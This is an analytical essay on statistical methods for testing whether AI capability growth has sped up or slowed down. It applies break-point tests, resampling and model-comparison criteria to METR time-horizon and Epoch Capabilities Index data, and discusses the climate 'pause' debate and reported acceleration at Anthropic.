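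Errors that only some models share distort the slope, while an error that affects every model equally leaves it unchanged. For example, when METR removed seven problematic tasks, the horizons of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max both rose by about 28%. On a log scale, that moves both points up by the same distance, so the growth between them stays the same.

### The pull of the first and last points

A model's score affects the fitted slope in proportion to how far the model's date is from the average date. GPT-5 is 42 days from the average, and Opus 4.5 is 151 days from it. If GPT-5 had scored 20% lower, the fitted doubling time would have risen from 120 to 125 days. The same reduction for Opus 4.5 would have raised it to 138 days.

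This is awkward for tests of a slowdown, because the newest model is always at the end of the series. A simple check is to leave out each model in turn and fit the line again:

| Model left out | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 120 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 158 days |
| o3 | 111 days |
| GPT-5 | 124 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95 days |

Dropping a middle model changes little, but dropping the first model leads to a quite different conclusion about the year than dropping the last. Leave-one-out fits are good for finding a point that the conclusion depends on, but they can't replace a confidence interval. Any two of these fits share two of their three models, so the range from 95 to 158 days makes the estimate look more certain than it is.

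Old models at the start of a series can also distort the estimate. *Think Fast* (2026) estimated time horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning first, and found a doubling time of 373 days, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691. Its main fits leave out GPT-2 and GPT-3. When those two models were included, the doubling time rose or fell steadily with the minimum horizon that the researchers chose to allow, whereas the minimum had little effect when they were left out.

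### Resampling, ranks and shuffling

A common suggestion for small samples is the bootstrap, which doesn't assume a bell curve. It draws new samples from the data with replacement, fits a line to each and uses the spread of the slopes as the uncertainty. Resampling the four models gives 256 equally likely draws. Four of these contain the same model four times and have no slope. Another 84, about a third, contain only two different models, so a line fits them perfectly.

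The slope of any resample is a weighted average of the slopes between pairs of models, so it can't be faster than the fastest pair (50 days) or slower than the slowest (188 days). Each extreme appears in 5.6% of the usable draws. A 95% interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end, so it runs from 50 to 188 days. The 90% and 99% intervals are identical to it because there are too few models for resampling to distinguish between these confidence levels.

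METR bootstraps its doubling times by resampling task families, tasks and attempts. Its interval of 107 to 161 days for growth since 2023 therefore covers uncertainty from the choice of tasks but not the scatter of models around the trend, so it is not comparable with the t interval above.

The Theil–Sen slope is the median of the slopes between all pairs of models. The median of the six slopes here gives a doubling time of 124 days, close to the least-squares answer. In a large sample, a few outliers barely move this estimate, but with four models that advantage disappears. An outlier at either end of the series distorts three of the six slopes in the same direction. Because the median of six numbers is the average of the middle two, it includes one of the distorted slopes.

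Ranks also give an interval for the Theil–Sen slope without assuming the residuals follow a bell curve, though the method still assumes they are independent and have the same spread. With four models, the widest such interval runs from the fastest pair to the slowest, again 50 to 188 days. Its true coverage is 11 in 12, or 92%, so four models can't give a 95% interval this way. With five models, the widest interval covers 98%.

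Permutation tests are nearly as limited. To test for zero growth, an analyst shuffles the scores among the release dates and counts how often the shuffled slope is at least as steep as the real one, in either direction. Four scores can be ordered in 24 ways, and here only the real order and its exact reverse give slopes that steep, so the p-value is 2 in 24, or 0.083. The smallest p-value possible with any four scores is 1 in 24, or 0.042, and with these release dates the scores would have to rise faster towards the end of the year to produce it. The t test gives 0.035 for the same question, but it assumes the bell curve. The permutation test is pointless here anyway, because record-setting scores rise by definition.

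Shuffling the three successive growth rates to test for a slowdown is no better. Three numbers have only six possible orders, so even if each growth rate is lower than the last, the p-value is one in six.

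## Testing whether the growth rate has changed

The basic test for a change in growth rate fits one line to the scores of models released before a chosen date and another to the scores of models released after it, then compares the slopes. The p-value is correct only if the date was chosen without using the scores. GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 meets this condition fairly well, because before any later model existed, people had already named it as the point where progress stalled.

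### Did progress slow after GPT-5?

The Epoch Capabilities Index has twelve suitable records between September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and April 2026. When several record-setting models came out on the same day, only the best one counts.

| Up to GPT-5's release | ECI | After it | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 7 October 2025 | 150.5 |
| 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 18 November 2025 | 153.4 |
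| 25 March 2025 | 144.9 | 11 December 2025 | 154.7 |
| 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 |
| 10 June 2025 | 148.0 | 5 March 2026 | 157.9 |
| 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 23 April 2026 | 161.3 |

The fitted slopes are 14.3 points a year before the break and 18.3 after it. The standard error of the difference combines the uncertainty in both lines:

SE = s × √(1/S₁ + 1/S₂)

s = √((R₁ + R₂) / (n − 4))

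S₁ is the sum of squared distances of the earlier release dates from their average, and R₁ is the sum of squared residuals around the earlier line. S₂ and R₂ are the same quantities for the later models. The 4 is the number of fitted parameters, a height and a slope for each of the two lines.

R₁ is 4.22 and R₂ is 2.14, so s is 0.89 points and the standard error is 2.33 points a year. With 8 degrees of freedom, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.31. Calculated from unrounded values, the difference between the slopes is +3.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +9.3 and a p-value of about 0.13.

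There is no sign of a slowdown after GPT-5. The estimated growth rate increased, though the change is not statistically significant. The interval is more informative than the p-value here because its lower end is a fall of only about a tenth. If the test's assumptions hold, these records are hard to reconcile with a halving of growth.

The test assumes that the scatter is the same on both sides and that the residuals are independent. Independence is as doubtful for the ECI as it was for time horizons. Choosing different models would also change the slopes.

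The estimate was very different in October 2025, when the next record, set 61 days after GPT-5, was only half a point higher. That works out at about 3 points a year, down from 14. The drop was weak evidence of a slowdown, because the earlier models scatter around their line by about 1 point each, so a slope between two scores 61 days apart has a standard error of nearly 9 points a year.

A better test for October 2025 is whether the new record falls inside the prediction interval from the earlier line. The line predicts 153.0 for 7 October, with a 95% interval of 149.2 to 156.7. The new record of 150.5 was low but inside the interval (p = 0.15). Epoch AI revises its scores a little as it adds data, so an analyst at the time would have had slightly different numbers. Within six months, five more records had turned the apparent collapse into an apparent speed-up.

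### The Chow test

The economist Gregory Chow proposed a more general test in 1960. It compares how well the two lines fit with how well a single line fits all the data:

F = [(R − R₁ − R₂) / 2] / [(R₁ + R₂) / (n − 4)]

R is the sum of squared residuals around the single line. Two lines always fit at least as well as one. The numerator is the improvement in fit for each of the two extra parameters, and the denominator is the ordinary scatter. If nothing changed, F should be around 1.

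For the twelve ECI records, the single line has a slope of 13.6 points a year and R is 11.79. F is therefore 2.71 divided by 0.80, or 3.41. This is below the 4.46 needed for significance at the 5% level, and the p-value is 0.085.

This is lower than the 0.13 from the slope test because the Chow test also responds to a change in the height of the line. On the day of GPT-5's release, the later line is 2.8 points below the earlier one. A significant Chow test doesn't show that growth changed, since a one-time jump or drop with the same growth on both sides can also produce one.

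### A jump in level or a change in slope

The distinction matters for forecasts, because a jump happens once while a change in slope keeps adding up. An analyst can allow for either or both at GPT-5's release:

| What may change | Drop in level | Growth before | Growth after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level and slope | 2.8 points | 14.3 | 18.3 | 0.13 for the slope |
| Slope only, with the lines joined | – | 13.0 | 14.4 | 0.61 |
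| Level only | 2.0 points | 15.4 | 15.4 | 0.10 |

Most of the apparent speed-up disappears if the lines have to meet. The difference in slopes shrinks from +3.9 to +1.4 points a year, with an interval from −4.6 to +7.4. That interval includes a drop in the growth rate of about a third, but still not a drop of half.

The best model doesn't get worse when the next one comes out, so the drop in level probably reflects the lull after GPT-5. At 14 to 15 points a year, a drop of 2.0 to 2.8 points is a delay of roughly seven to ten weeks. These scores are compatible with a brief pause in progress after GPT-5, but later models didn't add to the delay, so it isn't a lasting fall in growth.

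The joined lines are more natural if capability builds up gradually. Separate lines make more sense if there is a reason to expect a jump, such as a much larger model or a new training method. The analyst should choose before looking at the p-values, which here range from 0.10 to 0.61 on the same twelve scores.

### Searching for the break date

Analysts often choose which date to test only after seeing a bend there in a chart. This makes the ordinary p-value far too small, because some date in a random series will nearly always look like a turning point.

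Here is the Chow test at each split of the ECI records that leaves at least three on each side:

| Last record before the break | Growth before | Growth after | F | p-value for one date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March 2025 | 15.6 | 13.5 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| 16 April 2025 | 16.3 | 14.8 | 1.42 | 0.30 |
| 10 June 2025 | 15.1 | 16.0 | 1.78 | 0.23 |
| 7 August 2025 | 14.3 | 18.3 | 3.41 | 0.085 |
| 7 October 2025 | 12.9 | 17.4 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
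| 18 November 2025 | 12.9 | 18.3 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| 11 December 2025 | 13.1 | 25.6 | 2.02 | 0.20 |

An analyst can get a preferred result by choosing where to put the break. A break in March or April 2025 gives a slowdown, while a break in December nearly doubles the growth rate. However, the slope after the December break comes from three models released within eleven weeks.

If the growth rate had not changed, seven independent tests at the 5% level would still detect at least one change 30% of the time. These seven tests share most of their data, so their combined false positive rate is lower, but still well above 5%. Simulation can give the rate for any particular set of dates.

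The usual remedy is the sup-F test ("sup" is short for supremum, here the maximum), which goes back to Richard Quandt's work in 1960. It takes the largest F over all the candidate dates and compares it with the largest F that a similar search would produce if nothing had changed. The standard published thresholds assume long series and regressors without a trend, so a bootstrap is safer for a handful of AI models.

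The analyst fits a single line to the real scores, then simulates a new series on the same release dates by adding random scatter to that line, either from a bell curve or by resampling the residuals. The analyst repeats the search on the new series and keeps the largest F. After a few thousand repetitions, the p-value is the share of simulated series whose largest F is at least as big as the real one. The simulated search has to include every date the analyst considered, or the correction is too small.

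The p-value for the search is at most the smallest single-date p-value multiplied by the number of dates, a bound that can be calculated by hand. For the ECI records, the largest F happens to be the one at GPT-5's release, so the bound is 7 × 0.085, or 0.60. The same F of 3.41 therefore has a p-value of 0.085 for an analyst who chose GPT-5's release in advance, and between 0.085 and 0.60 for one who found the date by searching, because testing seven dates gives more chances to find a large F.

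### A searched break in research skill

The size of this correction is clear in a recent claim of acceleration. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models design machine-learning experiments and interpret the results. The same separate AI agent wrote and ran the code for every model, so that coding skill would not affect the comparison. A model's compute multiplier is the computing time the best human expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the computing time the model needed, so a model that needed half as much time has a multiplier of 2.

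The multiplier of frontier models doubled every 14.0 months until the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and every 3.0 months afterwards, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. That interval is far below 14 months and the two lines fit the data closely (R² = 0.96), which looks like strong evidence that the growth rate changed.

But when Jaffe and Sherburn scanned the possible break dates in trends fitted to 17 models, the largest F was 7.2 and its bootstrap p-value was 0.12, which doesn't reach the usual threshold. The search over dates accounts for this. For two separate lines through 17 points, an F of 7.2 at a date fixed in advance would have a p-value of about 0.008, which most researchers would call a strong result.

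Neither the narrow interval for the doubling time nor the high R² contradicts this. The interval treats the date of the change as known, but searching for a date tends to turn up one after which growth looks unusually fast or slow. A high R² is expected even without a real change, because two separately fitted lines and a freely chosen date can fit almost any short series closely.

I still wouldn't dismiss the acceleration, since a real break might also produce 0.12 in a series this short. The better reason to doubt it is that the models' final scores, which don't account for how much computing time the models used, show no acceleration. On that measure, performance doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period.

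### Estimating when growth changed

Segmented regression estimates the break date along with the slopes. In its simplest form, it joins two straight lines at a hinge:

y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − h)

The growth rate is b before the hinge date h and b + c after it. The computer tries many values of h, fits the other three parameters each time and keeps the date with the smallest sum of squared residuals. The ordinary formula again understates the standard error of c, because it treats h as known.

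With few models, the estimated date of a change can be very unstable. If the hinge can fall anywhere from the second to the second-to-last of the twelve ECI records, the best-fitting date is in mid-February 2026. Growth nearly doubles at that point, from 12.9 to 25.2 points a year, but only two records come after it.

Without the newest record, the best-fitting hinge is at 17 December 2024, where growth slows from 21.6 to 12.2 points a year. Adding that one model moves the hinge fourteen months later and turns the slowdown into an acceleration.

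The apparent slowdown depends entirely on how low the score of 12 September 2024 was, because that is the only record before the December date. An analyst who had the first eleven records and treated the December date as fixed in advance would have found the slowdown significant, with a p-value of 0.04. But the date was not fixed in advance, because it was chosen by searching the data.

One way to check a hinge is to remove some of the models at random, refit, and see how much the hinge's date changes. In an informal reanalysis of METR's record-setting models, the analyst did this a few thousand times, removing a fifth of the models each time. The median date was late April 2024, and the middle half of the dates fell between February and early May 2024. The 5th and 95th percentiles were the start of 2023 and mid-May 2024.

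The range is lopsided, so a break well before 2024 fits these scores much better than one in late 2024. An early break would count against the common view that reasoning models caused the faster growth, because OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024, months after nearly all of the resampled dates. However, each refit keeps four fifths of the models, so the spread of dates is narrower than the real uncertainty, and I wouldn't rule out reasoning models as the cause over a four-month gap.

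Ho and colleagues found a break at a similar date, April 2024, in the benchmark scores behind the ECI. In their fit, growth at the frontier almost doubles at the break, from 0.352 to 0.689 of their capability units a year. A single line through their frontier models gives 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67, which excludes both rates. If growth did change, the single line gives an average over two periods, which is a poor baseline for judging whether growth has slowed since.

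The agreement on April 2024 is encouraging, but the two series overlap, so it is closer to one detection than to two independent ones.

### The pause in global warming

Climate scientists argued for a long time about a break date that people chose after seeing the data. Surface temperatures rose unusually slowly from 1998 to 2012, a period that became known as the pause or hiatus in global warming. The 2013 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a trend of 0.05 °C per decade for those years, compared with 0.12 °C per decade since 1951.

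The year 1998 was exceptionally hot because of a strong El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific. That made it a misleading year to start a trend from, much like o3 in the time-horizon series. In the same report, the 15-year trend was 0.14 °C per decade starting in 1996 and 0.07 °C starting in 1997. Moving the start from 1996 to 1998 changed the trend almost threefold.

In *Change points of global temperature*, Cahill, Rahmstorf and Parnell (2015) used the whole temperature record to estimate when the warming rate changed. They found the last change around 1970 and no evidence of a later one. In *Global temperature evolution* (2017), Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill explained why comparisons over shorter periods had seemed to show a later change. Anyone who searches decades of noisy data for the flattest stretch will find a flat one, so a test of that stretch has to allow for all the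 others they could have picked.

They applied the same standard to an apparent acceleration. The years 2014, 2015 and 2016 each set a heat record. Three records in a row were compatible with a steady trend plus ordinary variation, as well as with the faster warming that some people inferred from them.

Fyfe and colleagues (2016) disagreed that the pause was an illusion. In *Making sense of the early-2000s warming slowdown*, they argued that surface warming had really slowed for a while and that scientists could identify physical causes. The two positions can be compatible, because a known cause, such as a shift in the Pacific Ocean, can explain why temperatures rose slowly in particular years even if the long-run trend never changed.

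Likewise, if companies had delayed a generation of AI models because of, for example, a chip shortage, that would be a good explanation of a flat stretch in the ECI. An analyst could also use this evidence from outside the scores to choose the break date without searching for it. But the flat stretch still wouldn't be a change in the long-run growth rate.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

The most prominent break in 2026 is an acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that progress has been 1.9 times faster since October 2025, as measured by AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR also described the result as Anthropic making as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

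EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that variations in the method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. This range is a third measure of the uncertainty, in addition to the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 and METR's broader range of 1.3 to 3.

The range from the method variations is the most relevant because it covers choices the analyst makes. Its lower end is close to no change. If anyone picked October 2025 because the trend in scores seemed to change there, the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow.

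Nobody could have chosen the date without knowing anything about the scores, because Anthropic had already published results for breaks around that time. In spring 2026, Anthropic included a section on its ECI trajectory in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above the company's previous best. According to a summary, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic fitted two lines that split at a chosen earlier model and divided the later slope by the earlier one.

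The measured change in growth rate depended heavily on the choice of breakpoint, even with the same data and method. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos results, reports that with a break at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. *Overview*, another summary of the card, reports ratios from 1.86 to 4.3 across different breakpoints.

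A single exceptional model can produce this pattern. By Anthropic's figures, Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend line for the company's earlier frontier models, a line that rose 13.6 points a year. If the later segment covers only half a year and Mythos is at the end of it, those 5.8 points can add nearly 12 points a year to the slope, even if Mythos was a one-time jump and the growth rate never changed. The effect is larger when the segment is shorter. The score was also less certain than usual, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model.

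Data that arrive after somebody has proposed a break are much better evidence, because they could not have influenced the choice of break. METR had such data from three of the unreleased models in the assessment, which finished training between July and October 2026, months after the Mythos card, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* These models should have fallen back towards the old line if Mythos was a lucky outlier, or risen parallel to the old line but above it if Mythos was a lasting jump.

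In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), Zvi wrote that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was a one-time jump at Mythos and that growth was otherwise unchanged, but that the internal models ruled this out. Adding the most recent internal models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

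The jump and the change in slope may both be real. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) used an AI model to redraw METR's chart with different trend lines. A jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also matched the points quite well. This was an informal fit without a test, and dprkay had expected a jump, but it shows how much of the 1.9 might come from a single jump.

The earlier period affects the ratio as much as the later one does, which is why METR was cautious about Anthropic's slow growth in the past. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, explains both breaks differently. It attributes the 2024 break in the ECI to OpenAI, whose models began improving about twice as fast when it introduced reasoning and then set most of the records. By this account, Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but began improving twice as fast in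 late 2025.

If that is right, each company doubled its pace once, perhaps for the same reason, and Anthropic took the lead after its own speedup. The frontier as a whole didn't double its pace twice. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, although EconoTimes says that METR had no decisive evidence for this. A test for a break can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both imply much the same bend in Anthropic's scores. But they have different implications for other companies, and for whether Anthropic's growth should keep accelerating or settle at its new rate.

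The public ECI records somewhat support the view that the break in Anthropic's growth rate was mostly specific to that company. Across all companies, growth after GPT-5 was 1.3 times the earlier rate when separate lines were fitted to the two periods and 1.1 times when the lines were joined, and neither change was significant. But the records end in April 2026 and leave out unreleased models, so they provide no evidence about the months in which METR's newest evidence appeared.

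## Comparing straight lines, bends and plateaus

Growth can speed up gradually or flatten towards a ceiling without a clear break. To tell these shapes apart, analysts fit several curves to the same records and compare them. Closeness of fit is a poor way to choose between the curves, because a curve with 12 parameters can pass through 12 records exactly.

### Penalties for extra parameters

In-sample error is the sum of squared residuals over the same records that the analyst used to fit the curve. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) start from this error and add a penalty for each parameter:

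AIC = n × ln(R/n) + 2k

BIC = n × ln(R/n) + k × ln(n)

R is the in-sample error, n is the number of records, and k is the number of fitted parameters, including the size of the scatter. Lower AIC and BIC values are better. AIC estimates how well the curve would predict new scores on the same release dates. BIC approximates how probable each curve is given the data, if all of them were equally probable beforehand. BIC penalizes extra parameters more heavily than AIC when there are eight or more records.

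With few records, AIC penalizes extra parameters too little. Its small-sample version, AICc, adds a further penalty of 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1), which grows quickly as k approaches n.

For the twelve ECI records, k is 3 for a single line and 5 for two separate lines that break at GPT-5's release:

| Criterion | One line | Two lines | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-sample error | 11.8 | 6.4 | Two lines |
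| AIC | 5.8 | 2.4 | Two lines |
| BIC | 7.2 | 4.8 | Two lines |
| AICc | 8.8 | 12.4 | One line |

The second line improves the first term of the formulas by 7.4. The penalty for its two extra parameters is 4 in AIC, 5 in BIC and 11 in AICc, so the second line scores better on AIC and BIC but worse on AICc.

Each criterion therefore has its own false alarm rate. If growth never changed, and the scatter is independent and follows a bell curve, the criteria would still choose two lines over one this often:

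| Records | AIC | BIC | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25% | 1% |
| 12 | 26% | 19% | 3% |
| 15 | 23% | 14% | 4% |
| 20 | 20% | 9% | 7% |

With a dozen records, AIC selects a bend in one in four series whose trend never changed, so a report that "AIC prefers a bend" is weak evidence of a change. With 10 records, by contrast, AICc selects a second line only if the ordinary p-value is about 0.01 or less, so it will miss many real changes.

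These rates also assume that the analyst chose the break date in advance. Counting the date as a sixth parameter raises the BIC of the two lines to 7.3, the same as for the single line. This correction still understates the effect of searching over dates.

### Predicting records that were left out

In leave-one-out scoring, the analyst removes one record, fits the curve to the rest, predicts the missing score, and repeats this for every record. The method has no explicit penalty for complexity, but a curve that follows the noise does badly because noise in the other records does not help predict the missing one.

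On the ECI records, the squared leave-one-out errors total 19.0 for one line and 19.4 for two, which is almost a tie. But 8.6 of the total for two lines comes from the record of 12 September 2024. That record is at the far end of a line fitted to only six records, so leaving it out changes the slope a lot. If we exclude the error for that record from both totals, two lines do better, with 10.8 against 15.6 for one line.

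Leave-one-out scoring also mostly tests how well a curve fills gaps, since nearly every left-out record has neighbours on both sides. This helps little in detecting a plateau, which differs from a steady trend mainly at and beyond the newest record.

Expanding-window cross-validation is closer to real forecasting. The analyst fits each curve to the early records only, predicts the later ones, then adds one record to the fit and repeats. When the first fit uses the first nine ECI records and the predictions reach up to six months ahead, the average error is 1.7 points for one line and 1.6 for two. The ranking again depends on a single record, the newest score, from April 2026. All three forecast windows include it, and without it the average errors are 0.6 points for one line and 1.3 for two.

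This method is particularly weak at detecting recent slowdowns. A bend can't improve a curve's score until several records have come in after it, and most of the windows in the average will predate the bend.

### The sigmoid of February 2026

The best-known claim of a plateau in METR's data comes from Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, dated 9 February 2026, they fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max:

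h = γ × σ(δ₁ × d + δ₂)

Here h is the horizon in minutes, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and timing. The fitted inflection point, where the horizon grows fastest in minutes per day, is 6 June 2025. METR had tried a sigmoid in its original paper and found an inflection point far in the future.

The ceiling is twice the horizon at the inflection date, because σ equals one half there. On METR's original tasks, o3 scored 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 scored 109 minutes in July. The curve must therefore have been at around 100 minutes at the June inflection, which puts the ceiling at about 200 minutes (3 hours 20 minutes).

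The proportional growth rate of a sigmoid is δ₁ × (1 − h/γ), which falls from the start and has already halved by the inflection. If the curve was right, the doubling time at the inflection in June 2025 was twice what it had been in the early years, and it would soon lengthen without limit.

Ge and colleagues reported a mean squared error of 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. No penalty for one extra parameter would reverse that ranking. However, they measured the errors in raw minutes, which gives nearly all the weight to the last few models. A 10% miss adds 299 squared minutes to the total for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes, but only 0.3 for the first GPT-4, at 5.4 minutes.

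METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, where a 10% error counts about the same for every model. So the table compared a curve fitted to minimise squared errors in minutes with one that was not.

METR (2026) lists scores on the original tasks for eight of the 15 models, enough for a rough check of how much the choice between minutes and logarithms matters. A sigmoid fitted in minutes has about a third of the squared error of an exponential fitted in logarithms when the error is measured in minutes, but nine times as much when it is measured in logarithms. The sigmoid puts the first GPT-4's time horizon at about half a minute, less than a tenth of what METR measured. In squared minutes, that miss adds no more error than a 3% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

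The same mismatch can also make progress appear to accelerate when it isn't accelerating. A curve that shoots up towards infinity, fitted to values in minutes, can beat an exponential fitted to their logarithms if both are judged in minutes.

Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the different loss functions (the quantities that each fit minimises) made the comparison unfair, and that all the errors were in-sample. Their phrase "not rigorous" refers to a second comparison, between METR's exponential and a model that multiplies two sigmoids, one for the capability of the underlying language model and one for the boost from training it to reason. This model had an error of 204 against METR's 340, but it also had more parameters.

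Another figure in the same table shows that these errors are weak evidence about shape. When both components grow exponentially instead, the error is 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's plain exponential. But the two-component version can come very close to a plain exponential if the boost from reasoning is negligible. It did worse because its parameters were fitted to successes and failures on individual tasks, under prior assumptions, and not to the horizons.

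### Where the ceiling went

METR objects to sigmoids because the early part of one looks just like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. For example, the best sigmoid through the eight scores from the original tasks levels off at about four hours. If we add one more score, Claude Opus 4.5's 289 minutes, the best fit becomes a plain exponential with no ceiling.

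METR had published that score on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date, but it is not among the 15 records. The score was already above the implied ceiling of 200 minutes.

On its own, the score was too imprecise to refute the plateau. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) said that the true horizon of Opus 4.5 might be 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. The lower figure is barely above the ceiling.

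Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released four days before the paper's date, is much harder to reconcile with it. METR's figure of 11 hours 59 minutes is 3.6 times the ceiling. The newer task set could explain part of the gap, since GPT-5 scored 55% higher on it than on the old one. But raising the ceiling by 55% brings it to a little over five hours, still less than half of what METR measured. METR also corrected its method, but that can't explain the gap because METR found that the correction lowered the horizons of recent models.

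Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranked the paper first in a mock hall of fame for misidentified sigmoids, ahead of forecasts that solar power was about to level off. The post argues that every exponential must end, but that this is no reason to expect it to end when someone happens to analyze it.

I think that is fair to the simple sigmoid, but the two-component model has not been ruled out. It put the inflection for reasoning at 6 June 2026, and its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so no measurement from early 2026 could have distinguished the two. By the time the forecasts diverge, the horizons are at or beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

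The paper's stated aim was also modest. It sought to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, without offering a rigorous forecast of its own. *Position*, a version for the machine-learning conference ICML, repeats that aim in its abstract, but its full title says that AI capabilities "Are Not Increasing Exponentially". The 15 records can't support that claim, because a sigmoid with a high enough ceiling fits them about as well as an exponential does. They could neither rule out a later plateau nor show that one had begun.

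### Four trajectories with the same past

In the LessWrong post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) compared the curves more fairly by fitting them all in the same way. METR first estimates each model's horizon and then fits a trend to the horizons. Moss instead estimated task difficulty, model ability and the trend in ability together, using METR's newer task set and models up to GPT-5.2 (December 2025). The analysis is Bayesian, so it starts from prior assumptions about the parameters and updates them with the data.

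| Trend in ability | Parameters | What it implies for horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | Steady exponential growth |
| Quadratic | 3 | Growth that keeps speeding up |
| Power law | 3 | Growth that can speed up or slow down |
| Saturating | 4 | Growth that levels off at a ceiling |

Moss compared the four curves with a Bayesian leave-one-out score. This is the sum, over all observations, of the logarithm of the probability that a curve gives to the actual result when that result is left out of the fit. The four scores differed by at most about 6 points. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability of success and the outcome, was 0.067 for all four. Adding METR's older data reduced the largest difference in leave-one-out scores to about 3 points.

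The saturating curve's forecasts almost never reached a horizon of one month, while the straight line, the quadratic and the power law would eventually pass any horizon. An equal mix of the quadratic and the power law gave an average date of about April 2031 for 80% success on tasks that would take a person 125 years, and the straight line gave a date roughly 1.7 years later. Moss concluded that the choice between the curves depends on prior beliefs.

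The four curves get similar scores, but this is less informative than it looks. If the score is calculated by leaving out one task result at a time, as is usual for this type of analysis, the model's results on the other tasks still determine its ability quite precisely, so the shape of the long-run trend hardly affects the prediction of the missing result. The scores would be similar even if one curve described the growth between models much better than the others.

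The choice of what to leave out also matters because repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI model attempted a task several times, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. An analyst who leaves out a single attempt can therefore often guess its result from the others. Nguyen and Fithian avoided this by leaving out whole families of related tasks, about a fifth of the 79 families at a time. The equivalent for comparing trajectories is to leave out whole AI models, preferably the newest, but then the analyst again has only a dozen or so observations.

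Korenblit added a fifth shape to Moss's analysis, a line with one bend. The best fit put the bend in early 2024, with the slope rising from 0.41 to 3.14 units a year. To compare it with the straight line, Korenblit used stacking, which finds the weighted mix of the two curves that best predicts left-out data. The bent line got 64% of the weight, which Korenblit called "a lean, not a clear win". Even an apparent sevenfold increase in slope barely distinguished the bent line from the straight one, so this comparison would have little chance of detecting a slowdown of a quarter or a half.

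If the data fit both a plateau and continued growth, a forecast needs some other basis. Astral Codex Ten suggests expecting an unexplained trend to last about as long as it has lasted already. Counting from 2019, that gives a median of seven more years and a 2/(7 + 2), or 22%, chance that the trend ends within two years. But if growth changed in early 2024, as several of the fits suggest, counting from then makes the current trend only about two years old, and the same rule gives a 50% chance that it ends within two years.

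### Epoch AI's eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared more curves on more measures and tested them on models left out of the fits. The four measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index combining several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML.

In the formulas, y is the score and t is the time in years since the first observation:

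| Curve | Formula or rule | Can growth slow down? |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | No |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Yes, from one group to the other |
| Piecewise line | BIC chooses between a straight line and one with a breakpoint | Yes |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t), with c ≥ 0 | No |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct², with c ≥ 0 | No |
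| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | No |
| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct), with c > 0 | No |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | No |

The researchers used expanding-window cross-validation, starting with enough data to give each curve at least four or five points. The first windows ended in January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML.

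They measured errors on the next observation and on all observations within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. They chose the six-month error as the main measure beforehand, so they could not pick the period with the most striking result. They also repeated the comparison with four ways of selecting models, and the broad conclusions held.

On three of the four measures, progress since 2023 had accelerated rather than following a single straight line, and fitting reasoning models separately from other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models showed a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that the test's unusual restrictions may explain this, but there was also only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably.

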